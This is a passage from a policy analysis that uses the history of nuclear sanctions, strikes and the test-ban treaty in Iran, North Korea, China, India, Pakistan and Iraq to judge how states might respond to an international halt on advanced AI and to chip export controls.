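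Supporters of sanctions say that the loss of oil revenue forced Iran to negotiate. Many Iranian officials instead credit the centrifuges, which gave Iran something to trade, and the American decision in 2013 to accept some enrichment on Iranian soil. A sanctioned state may thus build more while bargaining, to get more in return for stopping. Outsiders would have difficulty telling this buildup from a crash program.

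#### After the United States left the deal

President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step. Some of the biggest jumps came soon after attacks. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent in December 2020, days after gunmen killed the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and the government announced enrichment to 60 percent in April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, and going from 60 to 90 takes little further work.

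By November 2024, Iran's operating centrifuges had a capacity of about 31,400 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). The deal allowed 5,060 basic machines, each capable of slightly less than one unit a year. Iran's working capacity was therefore more than six times what the deal allowed, and this time it came largely from better machines.

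Fortune (2025) reported that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent rose by almost half between February and May 2025, from 274.8 to 408.6 kilograms. Iran was negotiating with the second Trump administration at the time.

Iran from 2015 to 2025 is the best evidence for backlash in any of these cases, because the country and its rulers stayed the same while the pressure stopped and started again. Its nuclear capability fell under the 2015 nuclear deal and rose well past its old level after the deal collapsed. But the 2018 sanctions punished a state that was complying, so they show what happens when a coalition breaks its side of a bargain, not when it presses a state that has never joined.

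#### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined in on June 22. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, but the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

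The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials later said damage from the bombing had stopped enrichment. If so, a few days of bombing did more to limit Iran's production capacity than decades of denial had. But Iran had already made 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and stored much of it in tunnels. By an IAEA measure, that was enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

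The strikes also left the outside world without most of its knowledge of the program. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The two sides signed a new inspection agreement in Cairo that September, but Iran terminated it on November 20, when the IAEA's board passed another resolution. In February 2026 satellite images showed vehicles moving around the tunnels at Isfahan. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28.

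The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the agency could not say how large Iran's stock of enriched uranium was, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped. The agency also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because since February 2021 inspectors had been unable to visit the workshops that make them. In November it still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

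The fighting has not produced a settlement. A memorandum in June 2026 called on Iran to dilute its enriched uranium in return for temporary sanctions relief, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). In October, Vice President JD Vance was still asking for a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity. Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough at the start of November, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026).

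Iran started work on centrifuges forty years ago and still has no known bomb. Technology denial and sabotage probably explain part of the delay, as does Iran's own caution, since for years it stopped short of building a weapon when it might have been able to. Nobody outside the country can tell yet whether the strikes have persuaded its leaders to finish one.

MIRI's draft would let a halt coalition bomb data centers as a last resort. The strikes on Iran suggest that a large data center would be as easy to hit as the halls at Natanz, but that the trained model could survive. A state can move and hide a model, as it can the uranium in Iran's tunnels, and can also copy it. Inspectors would probably be gone by the time anyone wanted to look for it.

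### North Korea

North Korea built its first plutonium reactor, at Yongbyon, without needing to buy much abroad. The reactor followed an old British design and started in 1986, a year after the country joined the NPT. When inspectors arrived in 1992, they found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. The United States considered bombing the site in 1994.

The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors it was building, and let inspectors watch them. A group of countries led by the United States promised to supply heavy fuel oil every year and to build two power reactors of a type less suited to producing material for bombs.

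North Korea produced no plutonium for the next eight years. The two large reactors would have produced many times as much plutonium as the small one, but they decayed so badly that North Korea never finished them. No embargo on any of these states did as much to limit a program that was already running.

Meanwhile North Korea was buying centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network. In October 2002 American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment program, and the following month the countries supplying the oil agreed to stop shipments. In December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor, removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and restarted the reactor in February. It then extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that had stayed under seal during the freeze, and tested a bomb on October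 9, 2006, less than four years after the freeze ended.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who has visited Yongbyon several times, thinks Washington made a serious mistake in 2002. In his view, the enrichment program was still far from producing a bomb, and by ending the deal over it, the United States freed a plutonium program that was ready to produce several. Officials who wanted to end the deal, such as John Bolton, thought a government cheating on one route to a bomb would never have given up the other.

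The enrichment program shows that North Korea's effort did not begin with the cut-off. But the dispute matters less for the timing of the first bomb, which used plutonium. If the freeze had lasted, North Korea would have had to wait for its centrifuges to produce bomb material, and it first showed foreigners an enrichment plant in 2010.

North Korea's arsenal then grew under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. The country had carried out six nuclear tests by September 2017, and SIPRI estimated that it had about 50 warheads in January 2025. The Security Council usually passed new sanctions in response to a test or a missile launch, so the program drove the sanctions at least as much as they drove the program. The fact that both grew together therefore doesn't show that sanctions sped up the program.

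The toughest sanctions, imposed in 2016 and 2017, cut off most of North Korea's legal exports. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North Korean economy shrank in both 2017 and 2018, but the weapons program continued. The government had given the program priority for money and skilled people, and ordinary North Koreans had no way to object to the cost. China also kept the economy from collapsing, and in 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

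As far as anyone can tell, the effort North Korea put into its nuclear program therefore changed little. Its capability barely grew while it was getting something in return for the freeze, and grew when it faced only pressure. A government this determined would also be difficult for a halt coalition to deal with, but it would depend far more on foreign suppliers for AI chips than North Korea did for a reactor of 1950s design.

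### China after the Soviet withdrawal

Mao Zedong approved a bomb program in January 1955, and in October 1957 the Soviet Union, China's only supplier, agreed to provide a sample weapon and technical data. In June 1959 it refused to send them, and in the summer of 1960, when China was in the middle of a famine, it recalled all its experts. Some Chinese leaders wanted to slow the program to save money, but Mao kept it going. The project took the code number 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal.

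China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, a little over five years after the refusal. This is probably the best example of a government using a foreign cut-off to strengthen national determination, and Chinese officials still cite the program as a model of technological self-reliance.

But the historians Shen Zhihua and Xia Yafeng stress how much Soviet training, plans and equipment China had already received by 1960, including most of what it needed for a uranium enrichment plant. John Lewis and Xue Litai, in an earlier history, give more weight to how Chinese scientists organized themselves to do the rest. China's choice of enriched uranium for its first bomb, which surprised American analysts who had expected plutonium, fits Shen and Xia's account. China's plutonium reactor, for which it had received much less Soviet help, began operating only in 1966.

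China would probably have built a bomb before 1964 if Soviet help had continued. The cut-off led China to put more effort into the program, or at least to protect it during a famine, but it still delayed the bomb. The delay was short because the Soviet Union withdrew so late. Similarly, China's chip factories bought foreign machines in bulk for years before the strictest export controls arrived.

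### The five cases together

The table leaves out states that gave up their nuclear programs, so it makes denial look less effective than it is. Taiwan is one of those states. The Carter administration generally succeeded in curbing Taiwan's program in the same years that it failed to curb Pakistan's.

| State | What it lost, and when | What it had decided before | Effort afterwards | Capability |
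|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Canadian help and most nuclear imports, 1974–2008 | Had already tested a device | Turned to home-built reactors | Power program late by a decade or more; little effect on the bomb |
| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant, 1978; US aid, 1977–78, 1979–81 and from 1990 | Bhutto ordered a bomb in 1972 | Already high; perhaps more determined | Bomb by about 1984, up to six years late; plutonium reactor only in 1998 |
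| Iran | Western suppliers from 1979, others in the 1990s; heavy sanctions 2006–15 and from 2018 | Secret centrifuge work from the mid-1980s | Rose under sanctions, fell under the 2015 deal, rose again after 2018 | No known bomb after 40 years; current state unknown since the strikes |
| North Korea | Fuel oil and promised reactors, 2002; trade sanctions from 2006 | Plutonium program from the 1980s | High throughout, partly in secret | Frozen 1994–2002; bomb in 2006; about 50 warheads by 2025 |
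| China | Soviet sample bomb, 1959; Soviet experts, 1960 | Mao approved a bomb in 1955 | Kept up through a famine | Bomb in 1964, probably somewhat late |

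## What comparative studies of nuclear proliferation find

China, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all continued their nuclear programs after suppliers cut them off. A fair count of how often pressure works must also include the states that gave up their programs and those that never started one. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the political scientist, nearly a dozen states began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades that followed. Miller credits most of this decline to the threat of American sanctions.

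### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

States that rely on the United States for trade, aid or troops have the most to lose from sanctions, so if they believe the threat, most of them never start a nuclear weapons program. Those that start anyway tend to have little to lose, and they are the ones the United States ends up sanctioning. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this selection effect makes sanctions look much less effective than they are.

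Suppose 32 states want nuclear weapons, and 20 of them depend on the United States. Half of those 20 and half of the other 12 would start a program if nobody threatened them.

| | Dependent states | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like a bomb | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Start if there is no threat | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Start despite the threat | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Stop once sanctioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |
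| Continue despite sanctions | 0 | 6 | 6 |

One dependent state starts a program because it doesn't believe the United States will carry out its threat of sanctions, and stops when the sanctions are imposed. The United States therefore sanctions seven states and stops one, a success rate of 14 percent. But only six programs last, compared with 16 if there had been no threat.

Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, finds that sanctions ended a nuclear program already under way in three of 22 cases, according to a set of reviews of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*). Such figures encourage the common view that sanctions alone rarely achieve what their senders want, which *Preventing Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Wallensteen and Bekaj 2025) also supports. But the low success rate doesn't prove Miller's argument that the threat of sanctions deters states from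 starting programs, because the rate would look the same if the threat had deterred nobody. He also needs evidence about the states that never started one.

In a sample of countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, states that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the threat of sanctions became credible. That happened in the second half of the 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring sanctions on states that took certain steps towards a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan fit the theory too. Both began their programs before the laws, when they had little reason to expect sanctions, and both gave them up under American pressure.

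Saunders and colleagues find this persuasive overall, but one reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the American laws. Another, Matthew Fuhrmann, suspects that the NPT, which came into force in 1970, caused some of the effect. The pattern remained when Miller controlled for whether each state had ratified the treaty, but the treaty may also have influenced states that stayed out.

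Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe believes the two superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because if either had let its friends build bombs, the other would have done the same. A halt led by the United States and China would benefit from similar cooperation. If China stayed out, states under American pressure could turn to it for help.

Miller's results are also about whether states start or stop nuclear programs, while the backlash claim is about how fast programs advance. His 19 failures could include some programs that sanctions slowed and others that sanctions sped up. This distinction matters more for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. Six nuclear programs are much less dangerous than 16, but if six of 16 AI programs continue and one of them belongs to the state closest to superintelligence, deterring the other ten doesn't delay the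 first success. If the sanctions also made that state try harder, the coalition could stop most of the programs and still make the danger arrive sooner.

Japan, South Korea and the Gulf monarchies depend on American protection, so Miller's theory suggests that a credible threat would keep most of them from starting a state project to build superintelligence. China doesn't depend on that protection and has spent years reducing its need for American technology. It doesn't seem to have started such a project yet, and threats work best before one starts. But a threat also gives its target time to prepare, as it did for YMTC in 2019.

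*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) credits American policy with helping to keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow since 1945 but argues that this policy is becoming less effective.

### Foreign help and home-built centrifuges

If withholding technology slows a nuclear program, supplying it should speed one up. Matthew Kroenig found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning help with bomb designs, bomb material or the plants that produce it. China's help to Pakistan is an example. He found no such effect from ordinary civilian assistance.

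Fuhrmann found that even peaceful nuclear cooperation, such as training or the supply of research reactors, made states more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced military threats. India's use of a Canadian research reactor supports this finding. But states that want a bomb also look harder for foreign help, so the correlation probably overstates the help's effect.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller finds that states with nuclear energy programs are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programs attract monitoring that can reveal secret weapons work, and they give the state more to lose from sanctions.

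Selling chipmaking machines to a state resembles selling it an enrichment plant, because the state can go on producing what it needs after relations break down. Renting it compute in a monitored data center is closer to supplying a power reactor and its fuel, because the supplier can see roughly what the customer is doing and can cut it off. Miller's finding is therefore a reason for a halt coalition to keep renting monitored compute to non-members, as MIRI's draft allows.

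Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department, thinks controls on nuclear technology have largely stopped working. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) studies the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s design. Kemp found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks this happened because countries' own abilities grew while the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same. Existing policies would not have stopped the centrifuge programs he studied, so he wants governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

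Libya's experience is a good reason to doubt that almost any country can easily develop centrifuges. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer 2016) reports that Libyan scientists worked on them throughout the 1980s with no results. Kemp's argument is stronger for countries with competent engineers.

A halt could make AI more like Kemp's centrifuge, because the technology an outside state was trying to match would stop advancing while the state's own abilities grew. Denying that state chips would then become less effective each year, even if the coalition never relaxed its controls.

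### Mismanagement and inward-looking governments

Jacques Hymans argues instead, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), that so many nuclear programs took decades mainly because they were badly managed. Where the state is weak, leaders tend to interfere with their scientists, reward loyalty over competence and set impossible deadlines. Scientists with some independence can correct their own mistakes.

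Braut-Hegghammer found much the same in Iraq and Libya. Some Libyan scientists didn't show up for work, and the government couldn't fire them because it had so few. Staff left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unreliable power supply would damage it. Sand clogged the pipes of Libya's Soviet-built reactor because nobody could filter the cooling water. Neither Saddam Hussein nor Muammar Gaddafi knew enough about nuclear science to tell how badly their programs were going.

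If Hymans is right, some of the delay attributed to embargoes would have happened without them, and a coalition should expect less delay from a well-run country. His argument also weakens the case against pressure, because a badly run state could respond with a huge increase in spending and still make no progress.

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares East Asia with the Middle East and argues that leaders who depend on exports and foreign investment to stay in power usually avoid nuclear weapons, because the bomb would put those at risk. Inward-looking leaders rely more on protected industries, the military and nationalism, so sanctions do less harm to their supporters and may even help some by keeping out foreign competitors. Miller similarly finds that since the late 1970s only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued the bomb.

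The governments most likely to face pressure should therefore respond to it worst. Pressure may also make a government more inward-looking, and each round of sanctions leaves less trade that can be threatened in the next. A halt coalition would do better to threaten ties that a state still values than to cut them all at the start. Chips may be an exception, because every chip the coalition sells in the meantime adds to the state's compute.

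### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Saddam Hussein had encouraged this belief in 1975, when he publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

In September 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, to work on a secret weapons program. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that after the attack Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

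These figures imply that the staff grew more than 17-fold and the budget 25-fold, but they are shaky. Reiter takes them from Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist, whose former co-author came to think Hamza exaggerated. Reiter puts the increase at about 15-fold in a footnote, and Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* puts it at tenfold. Even a tenfold increase in effort is far larger than any that researchers have linked to chip controls.

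For years the program made little progress. The scientists focused on electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight, and in 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990. A page of Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), reproduced by the Page 99 Test, describes Jafar nervously reporting in April 1987 that they could not meet the deadline. The method still didn't work reliably in trials, and they had neglected other methods to concentrate on this one.

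The program made better progress after Saddam put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. By August 1990, according to Reiter, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more. That month Saddam invaded Kuwait, and the war that followed ended the program. Jafar thought the centrifuges would have been ready in 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s.

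The strike greatly increased Iraq's effort, but the program began to make progress only when it could buy what it needed abroad. If suppliers had refused to sell centrifuge technology, Iraq's thousands of scientists might have had very little to work with.

It is harder to say whether the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with the reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons program but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes her description of the earlier work as "both directionless and disorganized".

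Jeremy Tamsett argued in 2004 that the strike succeeded, because it made Iraq switch from plutonium to uranium and Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He assumed the reactor could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year. Reiter cites much lower estimates: 1 kilogram from the CIA, 2 from the Iraqis, 4 from the French and 8 from the Israelis. Even an advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. French technicians were always at the site, and to divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times without their noticing. Iraq also had not solved several problems of bomb design by 1991, so plutonium alone would not have given it a bomb.

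Reiter argues convincingly that the Osirak reactor was not a quick route to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's claim that Iraq had no weapons program before Israel's 1981 strike on the reactor is less certain, since Hamza says Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Saddam might have organized a serious program later even without the strike, especially during his long war with Iran. The strike probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer, but nobody can estimate by how much.

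One case can't show what force usually does, and attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that limited strikes may halt a program for a time, but that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may become more dangerous afterwards. A leading AI power would be more like those states than like Iraq in 1981.

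### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI makes money. A government that gave up nuclear weapons could keep its nuclear power stations, whereas one that joined an AI halt would have to stop its companies from developing their most advanced products. A coalition would therefore need a larger threat to deter a state from pursuing AI. The coalition would also have less warning, because a state can get most of the way to dangerous AI for ordinary commercial reasons, without its leaders ever deciding to start a weapons program. However, the coalition would also have more to threaten, since AI companies need foreign chips and customers.

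Chip supply is much more concentrated than nuclear supply was. Pakistan lost its French reprocessing plant but got centrifuge parts from many smaller firms and help from China. Jayita Sarkar, a reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, notes that Washington found global nuclear trade extremely hard to control in the 1970s and 1980s. A state outside the halt that lost access to TSMC and ASML would have no comparable supplier. A chip embargo would need the cooperation of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which are based in Taiwan and South Korea, two places that gave up their bomb programs under American pressure. Kemp's pessimism about nuclear controls therefore applies only partly to AI, at least while dangerous AI still requires a great many advanced chips.

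AI also develops much faster than nuclear weapons programs. Iraq's program ran for almost ten years after the strike without producing a bomb, while the best public Chinese AI models are only seven or eight months behind American ones. The American threat that Miller studied took years to become credible, as Congress passed laws and other governments watched the United States enforce them. A halt coalition might have to convince an outside state within months. Physical projects such as chip factories would still take years, so the nuclear record is probably a better guide to how a state replaces its suppliers than to how quickly it trains a model with the chips it already has.

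The lesson about poor management is the hardest of these to apply. China's AI companies are competent and compete with one another, so a coalition can't count on the failures that held back Iraq and Libya. But if officials running a crash program merged the companies, chose one technical approach and punished people for reporting bad news, China might spend far more and learn more slowly, as Iraq did until 1987. If they mostly gave the existing teams more chips and left them alone, the program would be much more dangerous.

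## Whether an approaching ban makes states hurry

A government can speed up a program because it expects to lose the chance later, even if it resents no one. If a ban will take effect on a known date, a state has an incentive to finish beforehand any work it might later regret not doing. Friendly and hostile states both have this incentive, and it begins while the ban is still under negotiation.

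### Why a deadline makes waiting expensive

Suppose a state is considering a step such as testing a weapon or buying a large stock of chips. The step has a downside of C, in money and diplomatic trouble, and a benefit of B if the state turns out to need it, which has probability q. With no ban in prospect, the state should wait, because it then incurs C only if the need arises. The expected value of waiting is q(B − C), which is higher than the qB − C it would get by acting now.

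If p is the probability that a ban arrives before the need does and then holds, waiting is worth only (1 − p) · q(B − C). Acting now is worth as much as before, provided the ban lets the state keep what it has. With B = 10, C = 2 and q = 0.3, waiting is worth 2.4 without a ban and acting now is worth 1. Once p is above about 58 percent, acting now is better, even though the state values the step no more than before.

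A ban therefore causes no rush if nobody expects it to hold, or if it would cancel enough of the benefit, for example by making states hand over their chips. With the same numbers and p at 80 percent, the state would hurry only if it expected to keep more than 78 percent of the benefit under the ban.

The effect of longer notice is less obvious, because it lets a state take more kinds of steps but also gives it more time to find out whether it needs them. A month is enough to buy chips, for example, but not to build a factory. Most of the rush should come late, when waiting any longer would mean missing the date.

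### The last French and Chinese tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the best case for studying this. Governments negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. On May 11, 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended that treaty indefinitely. They set 1996 as the target for finishing the test ban and called on the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" until the ban took effect.

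China tested a bomb four days later. Johnson (2009) writes in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, that the Chinese military had planned the test for early May, and that diplomats from the other nuclear powers reportedly persuaded it to wait until the NPT conference was over. On June 13 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would conduct up to eight tests between September 1995 and the end of May 1996.

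France had not tested for three years before it resumed. According to The Independent, it had been late to realize that a ban was possible, and its official reason for testing was to calibrate computer simulations that would later replace the explosions. It stopped in January 1996, after six tests, and promised to dismantle its test sites. On June 8 China tested again and announced, in the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), that it would test once more before September and then stop. The Chinese government (1996) announced that last test on July 29 and began a moratorium the next day. Both countries signed the treaty when it opened for signature in September.

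The French tests are better evidence than the Chinese ones that an approaching ban makes states hurry, because China had never stopped testing. Chirac might have resumed testing even if no treaty had been coming, but a short series designed to end the need for testing makes most sense if he expected a ban.

### India and the test-ban treaty

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called in 1954 for a halt to nuclear testing, and India was enthusiastic when the talks began. It turned against the test ban treaty after the NPT extension, which left five states with legally recognized nuclear weapons and no date for giving them up. India wanted the ban to include a timetable for disarmament, and the nuclear powers refused.

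Negotiators then argued over the conditions for the treaty to take effect. Russia, China and Britain insisted that India, Pakistan, Israel and the five recognized nuclear powers all ratify it first. The chairman's draft of May 28, 1996, required ratification by every state with certain monitoring stations, including India. India called the pressure "coercive", announced on June 20 that it would not sign, and withdrew its stations six days later. A new draft on June 28 instead required ratification by 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors, and India was still among them.

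The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 10, 1996, by 158 votes to 3, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If the treaty was not in force by September 1999, the states that had ratified it could hold a conference on measures "consistent with international law" to speed up ratification. Indian officials took this as a threat of sanctions. India tested five nuclear devices on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan followed on May 28.

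Chellaney, in *Nuclear India*, makes the strongest case that the treaty caused the Indian tests. He argues that India had put off the decision for almost a quarter of a century and would have kept putting it off if the treaty had not made clear that its chance to test was closing. Blaming the treaty suits Chellaney's defense of India's position. But Ganguly (1999), in *Slouching toward Pokhran II*, also thinks the NPT extension created a new sense of urgency, and that Indian leaders wanted to test before other states could use the 44-state clause against them.

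The dates support part of this. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* reports that Prime Minister Narasimha Rao prepared tests in late 1995 but postponed them after American intelligence noticed and Washington objected. Atal Bihari Vajpayee reportedly ordered tests as soon as he took office on May 16, 1996, but his government fell after 12 days. Rao and Vajpayee belonged to rival parties, so the push to test wasn't limited to one party. Both attempts came before the chairman's draft of May 28, so that clause can't have started the rush, though the approaching ban and the NPT extension could have.

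In one respect the clause should have made India less hurried, because it let India block the treaty from taking effect. The treaty also could not legally bind a state that refused to sign. By May 1998, according to CTBTO, the organization preparing to enforce the ban, only six of the 44 states had ratified. But India could still lose the chance to test with tolerable consequences. *Lessons from India's Nuclear Tests* reports that Indian weapons scientists expected later tests to do more diplomatic, political and economic harm.

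Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, gives more weight to domestic politics. He doubts that Vajpayee's government feared sanctions from the 1999 conference, since other states had repeatedly said the conference would not impose any. Vajpayee's party, the BJP, had long wanted India to declare itself a nuclear power. It returned to office in March 1998 at the head of a shaky coalition, which survived a confidence vote by 274 to 261. Mistry thinks the government tested within weeks to strengthen its position. Ganguly objects that the tests did little to hold the coalition together, which is true, but Vajpayee could still have hoped they would help.

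Pakistan had tested its Ghauri missile on April 6, 1998, but Vajpayee said publicly that it was no threat to India. After India's nuclear tests in May, he told President Clinton that India was worried about China and about Chinese help to Pakistan. That fear was real and long-standing, and it had grown since India lost its Soviet ally. The fear helps explain why India wanted a tested arsenal, but not why India tested that May.

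The deadline probably explains why Indian governments began considering a test again in 1995 after so long, and the election explains why they finally tested in 1998. The 44-state clause seems to have influenced India's refusal to sign more than it influenced the tests, because it turned the treaty into a question of sovereignty. George Perkovich warned of this in a June 1996 memo that Johnson quotes. He thought the treaty should leave room for India to join later.

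After testing, India became friendlier to the ban. In September 1998 Vajpayee told the United Nations that India would not delay the treaty beyond September 1999. The deadline argument predicts this, since a ban restricts a state less once it has done what it wanted. But India never signed, and the treaty it had hurried to beat has still not taken effect. Shortly before its supporters' conference in October 1999, only 21 of the 44 had ratified it, according to Frontline.

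### Buying ahead of the chip controls

Chinese companies have had several chances to buy chips and equipment before American controls took effect. The best-documented rush was for high-bandwidth memory. On December 2, 2024, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on selling this memory to China and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks to China in those four weeks, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that the stacks were worth more than $1 billion.

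The buying had started before the announcement, because officials and journalists had been discussing the restrictions for months. Asia Times cites a Reuters report that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024, as companies prepared for a ban.

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained a total of 13 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At that ratio, the seven million stacks from the final month were enough for about 860,000 chips. Huawei was on course to make 805,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025, so four weeks' notice postponed the rule's effect on its production by about a year. The memory was useful only because Huawei also had 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC, obtained in violation of earlier controls.

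The effect on Chinese AI as a whole was smaller. Even if each 910C did as much arithmetic as an H100, which it doesn't, 860,000 of them would be about a quarter of the 3.3 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms seem to have now. Losing that much compute would set the firms back by less than three months if compute grows fourfold a year. The year may have helped Huawei more than this suggests, because it gave the company time to switch many of its chips to a slower memory that the rule did not cover.

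Chipmaking equipment bought before a deadline keeps producing chips for years, whereas stockpiled memory runs out. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. Some of this buying was ordinary expansion, but other purchases were clearly a response to expected controls. The memory-chip maker CXMT bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on the Entity List. Washington hadn't done so when Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025.

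Chinese buyers also gain time because supplier countries don't all act together. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late, or not at all. Chinese factories place rush orders with Japanese firms in the meantime. If an outside state can buy the same machine from several countries, it can keep buying until the last of them imposes controls.

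### A halt with a date

If governments negotiated a halt over many months, developers would have a reason to train the largest model they could before it began, especially if the agreement let them keep it. If a state tripled the compute for one run by pooling its chips, it could train a model it would otherwise have reached nine or ten months later. Such a run would be much more dangerous than a last round of nuclear tests, because it might produce the system the halt was supposed to prevent. France and China already had nuclear arsenals, so a few more tests changed little.

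The rush for chips would come mainly from states that planned to stay out. Under MIRI's draft, members would put all their large clusters in monitored facilities, including any bought during the talks, so a state that intended to comply would gain little from a stockpile, while an outside state would keep all of its chips. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia makes about 11.5 million H100-equivalents in six months. If an outside state with as much compute as Chinese firms have now could buy a tenth of those before a cutoff, its compute would rise by about a third. That increase equals less than three months of growth at a fourfold annual rate, but about five months if the cutoff slowed the state's growth to a doubling each year.

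An early freeze would remove most of the incentive to rush. States would stop large training runs and chip sales when the talks began, and negotiate the details afterwards. The 1995 promise of "utmost restraint" in nuclear testing shows that a vague commitment does little, and Mexico's proposal for an immediate moratorium on tests failed because some nuclear powers opposed it. The main drawback of an early freeze is that states would have to stop before inspectors could check compliance. The test-ban talks took more than two and a half years, while in Gan's model a follower six months behind catches a leader that has stopped in twelve months. A long freeze that left out the followers could therefore let them catch up before the treaty was ready.

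Freezing only chip sales would be easier, since a few suppliers could do it by themselves. But this would deny chips to states that had not yet refused anything, which would look a lot like containment and might make those states less willing to negotiate.

Short notice can prevent a buying rush if the rule takes effect before buyers can respond. The November 2026 rule on rented compute came into force three days after BIS filed it, too soon for a repeat of the memory rush. An export agency can surprise buyers this way, but dozens of governments can't debate and ratify a treaty without giving notice. Surprise also leaves allied suppliers no time to prepare matching rules, and when a government often acts without warning, companies learn to stockpile on rumors, as CXMT did.

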